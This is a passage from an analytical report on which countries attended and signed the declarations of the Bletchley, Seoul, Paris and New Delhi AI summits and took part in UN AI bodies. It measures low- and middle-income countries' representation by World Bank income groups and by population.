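# Whose voices count in international AI summits: country participation at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and the United Nations

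## The summits, the UN bodies and the country groups used to compare them

International AI summits are meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and at each of them governments endorsed a non-binding declaration or statement. Over the same years, the United Nations has set up its own AI bodies, including a forum open to all 193 member states.

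Hosts tend to describe the results of their summits in sweeping terms. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release on the Bletchley Declaration, describes a "world-first agreement" among 28 countries "from across the globe". In it, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, credits the agreement to "the world's greatest AI powers". The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published a day later, says the countries held "a broad and inclusive discussion".

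Sunak's phrase and the phrase about the globe describe different kinds of meeting. A meeting of countries from across the globe should be roughly representative of the world, whereas a meeting of AI powers need not be, and probably could not be. The Bletchley list fits neither description well, since it includes Kenya and Rwanda as well as the United States and China, and leaves out 165 UN member states. So when a host announces that the world has agreed on something about AI, that leaves open which countries attended and what each of them did. One government may have written the text, another may have signed it without helping to write it, and a third may have attended without signing.

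### Two tracks since 2023

The Bletchley meeting of 1 and 2 November 2023 dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which is why some writers count 29 signatories. In it, the governments resolved to broaden their cooperation "with further countries" and to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

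Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the hosts made "inclusivity" one of three priorities, alongside safety and innovation. They meant that AI's benefits should be shared fairly, which is a separate matter from who gets a say in the rules. In summit documents, the word "inclusive" can mean either.

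The Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and a shift in focus from safety to adoption and investment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

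India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced there that Geneva would host the next summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit.

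The UN track began on 26 October 2023, six days before Bletchley opened, when the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* records 39 members from 33 countries, chosen by the UN from more than 2,000 nominations. The Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. That same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they pledged to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

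A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members were appointed in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's report *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That figure counts the countries participants came from rather than government delegations, as does the figure of 100 countries for Paris.

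The summit and UN tracks are partly connected. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on commitments they had already made, at the UN and elsewhere. The summits continued and are now scheduled through 2028. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the next summit at the UN's Global Dialogue. He was speaking there for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). La Télé reports that Switzerland also wants its own summit to discuss the participation of developing countries.

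### Sorting the countries

Arguments about who counts at these meetings usually use labels such as "developed economies" and "the Global South". The World Bank's income groups are easier to check, because anyone can look up where a country falls. Every 1 July, the Bank sorts the world's economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income, based on gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. It converts this figure to US dollars by the Atlas method, which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. On the list for July 2025 to June 2026, an economy counted as high-income if the figure was above $13,935. Countries in the other three groups are the low- and middle-income countries, or LMICs. The high-income group is the closest measurable equivalent of "developed economies".

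Income groups are a crude measure. Nauru and Barbados are in the high-income group with the United States, but neither attended Bletchley. A country can also change groups without anyone becoming richer. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group mainly because a new census lowered its estimated population by 11.7%, and that Jordan rose after its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

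The list changes each year, so a fair comparison has to classify the countries at each summit by the list in force on the day. Most changes do not affect the LMIC total, because the country moves between groups below the high-income line. Ukraine, for example, was lower-middle-income at the time of Bletchley and upper-middle-income by Paris, so it was an LMIC at both. Only moves across the line change the total. Guyana crossed it in July 2023 because of its oil, according to the World Bank. A year later the World Bank moved Bulgaria, Palau and Russia into the high-income group, citing a large increase in military-related activity in Russia's case. Costa Rica followed in July 2025, according to the World Bank's *Understanding country income*. None of the six countries that rose in July 2026 crossed the line, and that list will still be in force when the Geneva summit meets.

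"Global South" is a political term for a group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states, with no agreed list of members. "Global Majority" is newer and refers primarily to people of African, Asian, Latin American and Indigenous descent, who make up most of humanity. Many writers use it as a substitute for "Global South", although taken strictly it also covers communities inside rich countries. Both terms overlap heavily with LMICs, but the cases where they differ complicate arguments about AI.

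China is the most important of these. It is an upper-middle-income country on every list from 2023 to 2026, and therefore an LMIC, but it builds frontier AI, and CSIS describes it as the main AI rival of the United States. An LMIC total that includes China combines one of the two leading AI powers with countries that have no frontier developers. The same total leaves out Chile, which the World Bank classifies as high-income throughout the period, although discussions of the Global South often include it.

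The United Arab Emirates, like Chile, is not an LMIC but can be counted as part of the Global South. This affects the count of summit hosts. Six countries have hosted a summit or are due to: Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the Emirates. India is the only LMIC among them, but there are two hosts from the Global South if the Emirates is included. Ukraine is an LMIC that hardly anyone would place in the Global South, so when it joins a declaration, it raises the LMIC count without adding a country from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

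Income groups are better for counting because the sorting does not depend on the politics of whoever does it, but they are not a proxy for power over AI or political allegiance. An LMIC percentage therefore only partly addresses a complaint that is really about either.

### The baselines

Whether LMICs were few or many at a summit depends on how many there are. *UN Member States on the Record*, from the United Nations, lists 193 states in total. The World Bank's totals cannot be used unadjusted, because the Bank classifies territories as well as states. Its list for 2025–26 has 87 high-income economies, but 23 of them, such as Guam, Aruba and Hong Kong, have no UN seat of their own. The 2023–24 counts below use OTHM's *World Bank Group country classifications by income level for FY24*, a British qualification body's copy of the Bank's list. The copy swaps the labels of the two Koreas, which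 does not affect the totals. The 2024–25 figures apply the following year's changes to this copy.

| Summit | World Bank list in force | High-income UN members | LMIC UN members | Unclassified | LMIC share of 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park and Seoul | July 2023 to June 2024 | 60 | 132 | Venezuela | 68.4% |
| Paris | July 2024 to June 2025 | 63 | 129 | Venezuela | 66.8% |
| New Delhi | July 2025 to June 2026 | 64 | 127 | Ethiopia, Venezuela | 65.8% |

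Roughly two in three member states are LMICs, and the share declined slightly over the period. Part of that decline is an artefact of the World Bank temporarily suspending its classification of Ethiopia, previously a low-income country, which removed it from the LMIC count even though it had not become a high-income country.

LMICs' share is higher when measured by population. They had 6.79 billion people in 2025 (World Bank, *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries*), or 82.7% of the world's 8.22 billion (World Bank, *Population, Total for World*). High-income countries had the remaining 1.42 billion (World Bank, *Population, Total for High Income Countries*). The two groups add up exactly to the world total, so no unclassified country has been left out. The United Nations (2024) gives a similar estimate of world population for 2024, 8.2 billion compared with the World Bank's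 8.14 billion.

The population figure needs correcting for the earlier summits because the Bank appears to apply its current groups to every past year. This leaves Russia out of the LMIC total for 2023, when it still belonged in that group. Adding back its population of roughly 144 million raises the LMIC share at the time of Bletchley from 82.5% to about 84%. This is consistent with an opinion piece published by Inter Press Service in July 2022, which put less than 16% of the world's people in high-income countries. About 84% is therefore the right comparison for Bletchley and Seoul, and about 83% for Paris and New Delhi.

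The two baselines reflect different ideas of fairness. Counting states treats Rwanda and India equally, as votes in the UN General Assembly do. Counting people gives great weight to China and India, which have about a third of the world's population, so a summit with those two and no other LMIC would still look fairly representative by population. Those two countries would add much less to a count of states. If the 28 countries at Bletchley had mirrored the UN's membership, about 19 would have been LMICs, but ten were.

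A shortfall of that kind describes which countries took part. It is a reason to object only if a summit on frontier AI should resemble the UN, and a host who set out to gather the leading AI powers would reject that premise.

### Five ways of taking part

Much of the disagreement about these forums arises because people mean different things when they say a country took part. Attending means a government sent someone to the meeting, in person or, as with the leaders at Seoul, by video. Signing means a government let the host list it as endorsing the outcome document, the non-binding text that a summit issues. Drafting means holding a position, such as host, co-chair or working-group co-chair, from which a government can shape that text before it goes to others for endorsement. An expert seat belongs to a person. Members of the UN Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan or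 Brazilian member did not speak for Kenya or Brazil. Universal membership means every UN member state belongs to a forum by right, without an invitation from a host.

At Bletchley, the countries that attended also agreed to the declaration, and the UK's single list of countries "represented" covers both. Attendees and signatories have differed since then. New Zealand, which was not on that list, joined the Bletchley declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. The United States sent its vice president, JD Vance, to Paris but did not sign the declaration there. More than 100 countries had participants in Paris, and many others did not sign either.

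A summit's list of countries does not show which countries have experts on UN panels or belong to UN bodies open to all states. A state may have a national on a UN panel but no influence over what the panel writes. It may also belong to the Global Dialogue by right but lack the staff to make much use of it. Membership still has some value for countries that would otherwise have no seat anywhere. The Advisory Body found in 2024 that 118 countries were in that position, belonging to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

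## Attending: who was invited and who was in the room

A country that a host lists as attending a summit may have sent its president, a minister, an official or the ambassador who already lived in the host city. Its government may also have sent nobody, if the only person there from that country was a professor or a company founder with a separate invitation. An invitation doesn't establish attendance either, because a government can accept and then not come.

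These levels affect what a country can do at the meeting. A minister can usually agree to something on the spot, while an official would have to ask their government first. A researcher cannot agree to anything on a country's behalf, but may know more about the technology than the delegation does. Britain published lists of governments and organisations for Bletchley and Seoul, which make it possible to count at least some of these levels. For Paris and New Delhi, the available figures are mostly totals that the hosts announced.

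### The cap on guests at Bletchley

Britain decided early to keep the first summit small. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction for prospective participants set a limit of "around 100 participants", on the grounds that the summit's objectives required "a small and focused discussion". Places would go to countries, academics, civil society groups and companies that had "already done thinking in this area". The British technology news site UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, also said Bletchley Park was a small venue. Clifford said many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was pulling up the drawbridge, and said the aim was to scrutinise firms whose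 systems might be dangerous.

These are fair reasons for a small meeting, but they do not determine whom to invite, since a hundred people can come from almost anywhere. Inviting people who have already worked on frontier AI favours countries with established research institutes, and inviting the builders of the most powerful models favours the United States.

People without a place at the summit could take part in other ways. Britain ran four official workshops beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, and promised that the results would feed into the summit's planning. All four partners were British, and the first workshop was partly about "existing UK strengths on AI safety". Anyone in the world with an internet connection could also put questions to Clifford on X and to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on LinkedIn,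 but Britain made no similar promise that these would feed into the planning.

The hosts exceeded their own cap of 100 people, and the UK government counted about 150 representatives in its summary after the event. The guest list had 120 governments and organisations on it besides the host, so attendance would have exceeded the cap even if each had sent only one person. The cap is therefore a weak explanation for the absence of any particular country.

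### Who was on the list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list, last updated the day before the meeting, includes 27 governments besides Britain's. Ten are from low- and middle-income countries: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Rwanda was the only one in the World Bank's low-income group, and Brazil was the only one from Latin America.

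In the rest of the list, seven of 86 organisations (8%) were based in LMICs, compared with 37% of the invited governments. Four were among the 46 academic and civil society bodies: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in The Gambia, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The other three were among the 40 companies and related bodies: Alibaba and Tencent from China, and Rise Networks from Nigeria.

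Not all seven organisations are independent of government. The African Commission is a human rights body of the African Union, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution. Four of the seven are Chinese, which leaves three for all other LMICs, where well over five billion people live. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine sent government delegations, but the list included no university, company or civil society group from any of them. Among LMICs, only China and Nigeria had both a government and a non-government guest.

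About 35 of the 46 academic and civil society bodies were based in the United States or Britain. The University of Oxford appears three times, under its own name and through its Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. UKTN found in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States. It classed 34 as technology companies, of which 18 were large established firms and 16 were start-ups and scale-ups, mostly the older and larger ones.

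A weakness of counting by headquarters is that a Kenyan researcher employed by an American foundation would count as American. The list doesn't name individuals, so the nationalities of the people in the room are unknown, and some may well have come from countries that had no organisation on the list.

Small and medium-sized businesses in rich countries also had trouble getting in. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that executives of medium-sized listed technology companies were frustrated because the invitations had gone to companies with the largest models. But the hosts did not apply that rule strictly. The list also includes techUK, the security firm Trail of Bits, the Omidyar Group and Rise Networks, none of which builds frontier models. The hosts could presumably have included a few similar organisations from India or Brazil.

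### The smaller meeting on the second day

Not every government at Bletchley could attend every session. On 2 November, a smaller group of leaders met AI companies to discuss testing new models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement on that session lists ten companies, the European Union and ten countries, none of them low- or middle-income: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain.

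The session's aim of connecting governments with the firms "developing AI within their countries" does not explain the selection very well. No Australian or Singaporean company was among the ten, while China, which was not listed, had two large AI developers at the summit. The governments' plan to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" fits better. China had the capabilities, which suggests that its absence had more to do with interests. The governments also said they would look to support safety testing with "developing country partners", but none was listed as present.

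The published list may not be complete. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, joined closed-door meetings of government leaders that day, though this was not public at the time. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* differs somewhat, reporting that the organisers of the first two summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

Other sessions were more open. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI and called for an international network of safety institutes in his closing remarks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries also record a second-day roundtable on priorities up to 2028, chaired by the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden. So a country or institution outside the leaders' session could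 still speak at the summit, but it missed the discussion in which governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing.

### New Zealand and Chile

Britain's guest list was wrong about at least one country, New Zealand, which it listed as a confirmed government. The National (2023), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also named New Zealand among the governments attending. Two days later RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the country was not at the summit (*A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit*, 2023).

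RNZ is the more believable source here because its report came after the event and agrees with the UK government's list of the countries represented. The newspaper may have worked from the guest list. It is less clear why New Zealand stayed away. IT Professionals NZ's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* speculated that the country's not signing might have had to do with the new government, which had not yet taken office. That would explain its absence just as well.

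Chile, by contrast, was not on the guest list but was among the countries represented. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, the Chilean foreign ministry's submission to the UN on military AI, supports the later record by citing the country's participation in the summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It does not say whom Chile sent or at what level.

Replacing New Zealand with Chile leaves the LMIC count at ten, because both are high-income countries, but it changes the count of Global South countries. With a list this short, this one late change also doubles Latin America's representation at Bletchley, from Brazil alone to Brazil and Chile.

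### Seoul: fewer governments on the list, and a video link

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list is shorter than the Bletchley list in every category. It has 20 governments, including the two hosts, and six of them are LMICs: China, India, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Four of the ten LMICs on the Bletchley list (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria) were missing, compared with four of the 18 high-income governments. Rwanda was the only African government left on the list, and there was none from Latin America.

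| Group on the published lists | Bletchley total | From LMICs | Seoul total | From LMICs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 10 (36%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 4 (9%) | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | 3 (8%) | 18 | 1 (6%) |

The LMIC share of academic and civil society bodies rose to 22% at Seoul because the list was shorter. The two LMIC organisations in this group, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, had both been at Bletchley. The only LMIC company was Tencent. No LMIC other than China had a non-government organisation on the Seoul list.

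The government count, however, is probably too low. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme says the ministers' session "includes representatives from 30 countries", ten more than the participants list shows. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says 27 countries signed the ministers' statement. New Zealand was one of them, according to the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, but it is not on the list. Neither is Chile, which says it took part. Signing does not prove that a country had someone in Seoul, but the programme and Chile's account both suggest that more governments attended than the list shows. Six is best read as the minimum number of LMIC governments, and some of the four that seem to have dropped out may have attended.

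South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' video session. The hosts did not use the video format to bring in more leaders from poorer countries, though it might have let them do so at almost no cost, since nobody needed flights, hotels or visas. In the programme, they asked "a limited number of participants" to report on what they had done since Bletchley, and CSIS says that the organisers followed the earlier invitation list and again left China out of the leaders' meeting.

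CSIS also reports that attendance was down, which it considers normal for an event the hosts had billed as a "mini summit". South Korea ran a second conference, the AI Global Forum, in the same place on the second day, with mostly the same participants.

### Paris: a thousand people, and no list by country

The French government decided to "go big", according to CSIS, whereas Britain had kept to a smaller group of countries with more advanced AI. More than 1,000 people took part, including several dozen heads of state. The larger crowd made agreement harder, in CSIS's view, but it suited France, which wanted investment in French AI and announced more than €109 billion of it.

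Sources differ on the size of the summit. News.mc, a news site in Monaco, reported 1,500 participants in total. China Daily (2025) quoted the organiser's figures of nearly 100 countries and more than 1,000 people from companies and civil society alone. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that Australia had joined "over 90 other countries". Before the summit, the French development agency AFD had predicted more than 100 heads of state, which was several times too many if CSIS is right.

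The best-known figure for Paris, over 100 countries, comes from the summit's own final statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes companies, researchers and civil society among the participants, so one start-up founder from Senegal would be enough to add Senegal to the count. The figures in the Australian and Chinese reports sound more like counts of governments, but neither report defines what was counted. France does not appear to have published a list of attending governments, so nobody can calculate an LMIC share for Paris, as is possible for Bletchley.

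If people came to Paris from 100 UN member states, at least 36 of those states must have been LMICs, even if all 63 high-income members and unclassified Venezuela were there. Australia's lower figure gives a minimum of about 28. Either would be a large increase on the ten at Bletchley. These minimums don't show how many of the LMICs had a minister, or any official, in Paris.

Individual reports give a partial picture of who attended the Paris summit. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing. RTÉ listed him among the expected leaders, along with JD Vance and the prime ministers of Canada and Greece. The consultancy Dalberg describes ministers from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo discussing data centres and computing power around the summit. Ghana and Togo had not been on the Bletchley or Seoul lists. The African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025) records that one of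 its commissioners took part.

Some rich countries also sent low-level delegations. An ambassador and a senior official led Monaco's. The Australian delegation in its department's photograph consists of officials and the ambassador to France, although Australia had a place on the summit's steering committee. A count of ministers would therefore miss rich governments as well as poor ones, including some that were closely involved.

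The French summit also had different levels of access. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* programme scheduled a forum for governments, businesses, researchers, artists and civil society on 10 February and the leaders' plenary on 11 February, with more than 100 side events around them. Much of the African presence was outside the plenary. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which coordinated the non-government side of the summit, brought 50 "AI for good" projects to the main venue and held discussions about AI in Africa. It also helped organise a closed meeting of ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, alongside the summit. Such a meeting may be more useful to a digital minister from a small country than a few minutes in a plenary, but there is no guarantee that the countries with frontier developers will hear what the ministers decide.

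### New Delhi

The summit in India was larger still. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a post on the website of NeGD, the Indian government's digital agency, reports that about 600,000 people attended in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries. The attendance figure is for a public event with a large business exhibition, so it is not comparable to Bletchley's 150 guests.

The Indian foreign ministry gave a more useful breakdown, which the news agency ANI reported in *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026). The ministry counted 20 world leaders, 45 other delegations at ministerial level and 100 countries in all. If those are 100 governments, about 35 sent neither a leader nor a minister. The spokesman also cited 30 delegations from Europe as evidence that the summit was global and not only for the Global South. Capital FM's *Modi hosts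 global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* reports 60 ministers, which may be consistent with the ministry's 45 delegations, since one delegation can include several ministers.

The High Commission of India in Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) names the 20 leaders who planned to attend, including vice presidents and a crown prince. Seven of them (35%) were from LMICs (Bhutan, Bolivia, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mauritius, Serbia and Sri Lanka). This is almost the same as the LMIC share of governments at Bletchley, even though India is itself an LMIC and the Global South was a theme of the summit. Eleven of the 20 leaders were European. The only African countries were Mauritius and Seychelles, both islands in the Indian Ocean, and Seychelles is high-income.

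Below the leaders, the range of countries was probably much wider. The calculation used for Paris gives at least 34 LMICs among 100 member states, and the true number is likely to be higher. New Zealand, absent from Bletchley, also attended. The *Report on Overseas Travel* (2026) from MBIE, the country's business ministry, describes New Delhi as the first of these summits where a minister represented New Zealand. The minister, Shane Reti, took part in the plenary and met three Indian ministers. Such meetings can be a good part of a small country's reason to attend.

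### What kept people out

Invited governments could generally get to these meetings, and the practical obstacles fell mainly on non-government guests. At Bletchley, these guests learned they had a place a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average worldwide. A researcher in Lagos or Nairobi needed a visa for a short visit, unlike one in Boston, and so had perhaps a week to spare. Universities and civil society groups in poorer countries also often have no budget for a long-haul flight at short notice.

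It is hard to say how much of the 8% these obstacles explain, because Britain published the names of those who had confirmed but not those it had invited. The list therefore doesn't distinguish an organisation that could not get a visa from one that was never invited. The selection process was also opaque. If few LMIC organisations received invitations, faster visas would have changed little.

Access remained a problem at the larger Paris summit. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), published by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, Konstantinos Komaitis says it was extremely difficult for any civil society organisation to get in, even though France had made their participation a priority. He also says governments did not engage directly with the other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. More than 100 organisations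 and individuals had already called Bletchley a "closed door event" in an open letter, nen.press reported in 2023.

Komaitis's complaint also covers civil society from rich countries, so it is not evidence of a bias against LMICs in particular. But restricted access disadvantages some groups more than others. A Paris group that fails to get a ticket can take the metro to the side events and may know someone in the French delegation, while a group from Accra has to decide whether to buy flights before it knows which rooms it can enter. Online access helps with part of this. AFD's conference on AI for development, held around the summit, was by invitation only in person but free to watch online, with translation between French and English. Online viewers could follow the discussion but could not speak to ministers informally afterwards.

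## Signing: which countries endorsed each declaration

Signing a summit declaration is a much smaller commitment than signing a treaty. No parliament has to ratify the text, and a government that later ignores it breaks no law. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice to member states about the Paris statement, classes the text as an "NBI", evidently short for non-binding instrument.

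A signature still has some political weight, because other governments, journalists and campaigners can quote the text back at the governments that endorsed it. How much they can hold a government to depends on the verbs in the declaration. At Bletchley, governments said they "resolve" to support a research network on AI safety and to keep up a global dialogue. But in the New Delhi declaration, in the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments mostly "take note of" voluntary initiatives, which does not oblige them to join those initiatives or even approve of them.

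A government doesn't have to attend a summit to sign its declaration. New Zealand, for example, endorsed the Bletchley declaration late, and several countries joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit ended. A signature is therefore good evidence that a government was willing to put its name to a text, but weak evidence of anything else. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because the government may have refused, been waiting for clearance from its ministries, or never been asked.

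### The count

The counts below use the World Bank list in force at each summit. They leave out the European Union, which is on every signatory list, and all other organisations.

The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60 signatories to the Paris declaration. Two are the European Union and the African Union Commission, the African Union's executive body, which leaves 58 countries. ACPE's *World Bank List of Economies July 2024* (2024), a copy kept by an American body that accredits pharmacy degrees, lists 39 of the 58 as high-income. The Vatican has no income group because the World Bank does not normally classify places with so few people. The other 18 countries, or 31% of the 58, are low- and middle-income countries (LMICs): Armenia, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Djibouti, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand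 and Ukraine.

The same method gives these results for all five texts:

| Text | Countries | LMICs | LMIC share | African countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 10 | 36% | 3 | 1 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 | 9 | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 | 18 | 31% | 7 | 1 |
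| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 | 40 | 44% | 12 | 3 |

The number of LMIC signatories nearly doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but their share fell from 36% to 31%. Some reports give a total of 61 countries for Paris, three more than the Canadian list. If those three joined later, the LMIC share would be 34% (21 of 61) if all three were LMICs and just under 30% if none were. Either way, LMICs made up about a third of the signatories in Paris, as they had at the first two summits.

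New Delhi is the first summit at which the LMIC share clearly rose. Late joiners made little difference, since LMICs were already 37 of the 86 signatory countries (43%) when the summit closed. Ethiopia also signed, but it is not in the LMIC column because the World Bank did not classify it that year. This can happen when the Bank lacks recent income data, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Including Ethiopia would bring the New Delhi total to 41 LMICs, or 46%.

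That is still well below the 66% of UN members that are LMICs. The gap is clearer in the share of each group that signed. At New Delhi, 49 of the 64 high-income UN members signed (77%), compared with 40 of the 127 LMICs (31%). At Bletchley, the figures were 30% and 8%. Both groups have become much more likely to sign, but high-income countries are still more than twice as likely to sign as LMICs.

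Nearly all the growth in LMIC signatures has come from middle-income countries. Rwanda was the only low-income signatory at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The Gambia and Mozambique joined it at New Delhi, making three of the 25 countries on the World Bank's low-income list. Uganda, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people, have not signed any of the five texts.

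Some of that growth also reflects India's location. India was the only South Asian signatory before 2026, but Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka also signed in New Delhi, though Pakistan did not. Latin America and the Caribbean went from four signatories in Paris to 13 in New Delhi, overtaking Africa, which had 12 even though it has 54 UN members to the region's 33.

Only five LMICs signed all four of the texts that had any LMIC signatories: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine. The others signed only some of them, so there was a fair amount of turnover that the totals don't show.

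### Why the share did not rise in Paris

France invited far more countries than Britain had, and many of the newcomers were LMICs. But the LMIC share of signatories did not rise, mainly because more EU members signed. Six signed at Bletchley, and all 27 signed in Paris. The 21 additional members account for most of the net increase of 30 signatories, and all were high-income, since Bulgaria had by then moved into that group.

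The 27 EU member states largely decided together to endorse the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union recorded that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. After that vote, it would have been odd for a member state not to sign.

Leaving out EU members changes the trend considerably. LMICs were 10 of the 22 non-EU signatories at Bletchley (45%), 18 of 31 in Paris (58%) and 40 of 63 in New Delhi (63%). They make up about 77% of UN members outside the EU, so they were under-represented at all three summits, but by less each time.

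EU members can reasonably be counted separately or as a single bloc. They are sovereign states with separate votes at the UN, and discussions of their AI industries usually treat France and Germany as separate countries. But they approved this text together, and LMICs have no bloc that delivers signatures in the same way. The African Union Commission signed in Paris, but only seven African countries did. The flat overall share accurately describes the list of signatories but understates how widely the French sought signatures outside Europe.

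### Weighting by population

A week after the Bletchley summit, the British minister Paul Scully said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the declaration's 28 signatories represented "a majority of the world's population and economy".

He was right about population. The ten LMICs at Bletchley have about 3.9 billion people and the 18 high-income countries about 1 billion, by rounded estimates for 2024. Together they have 4.9 billion of the world's 8.14 billion people, or 60%.

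However, the majority Scully claimed depends on both India, with about 1.45 billion people, and China, with about 1.41 billion. If either had not signed, the signatories would represent 43% of the world's population. If neither had signed, the other 26 governments, including those of the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, would represent 25%.

The next table uses 2024 populations for every summit, so the differences come from the lists and not from population growth. It counts Ethiopia as an LMIC.

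| Text | Signatories' share of world population | LMIC share of the people in signatory countries | LMIC share without India and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 60% | 79% | 50% |
| Seoul leaders | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Seoul ministers | 42% | 70% | 48% |
| Paris | 59% | 84% | 62% |
| New Delhi | 75% | 78% | 58% |

By population, most of these lists look fairly representative. About 79% of people in Bletchley's signatory countries lived in LMICs, close to the worldwide share of 84%, but this is mostly because of India and China. Excluding those two countries, the share falls to half among Bletchley's signatories, compared with about three quarters worldwide.

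In Paris, the LMIC share of the signatories' population almost exactly matches the world average, partly because the United States and Britain refused to sign. If they had signed, the share would have fallen to 78%. It is doubtful that people in poorer countries gain much when their share rises because rich countries refuse to sign.

A better measure may be the share of people in LMICs other than India and China whose government signed. It was about a quarter at Bletchley, a little under a third in Paris and about half in New Delhi. This share does not rise when a rich country drops out, and it has risen more steadily than the country shares. After four summits, about half of the people in those countries live under governments that have not signed the most widely endorsed text.

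### Two texts and two lists in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers, with very different signatories. On 21 May, leaders agreed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its ten signatories are the same high-income countries that met AI companies in the smaller session at Bletchley. The leaders also endorsed an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers back to that session.

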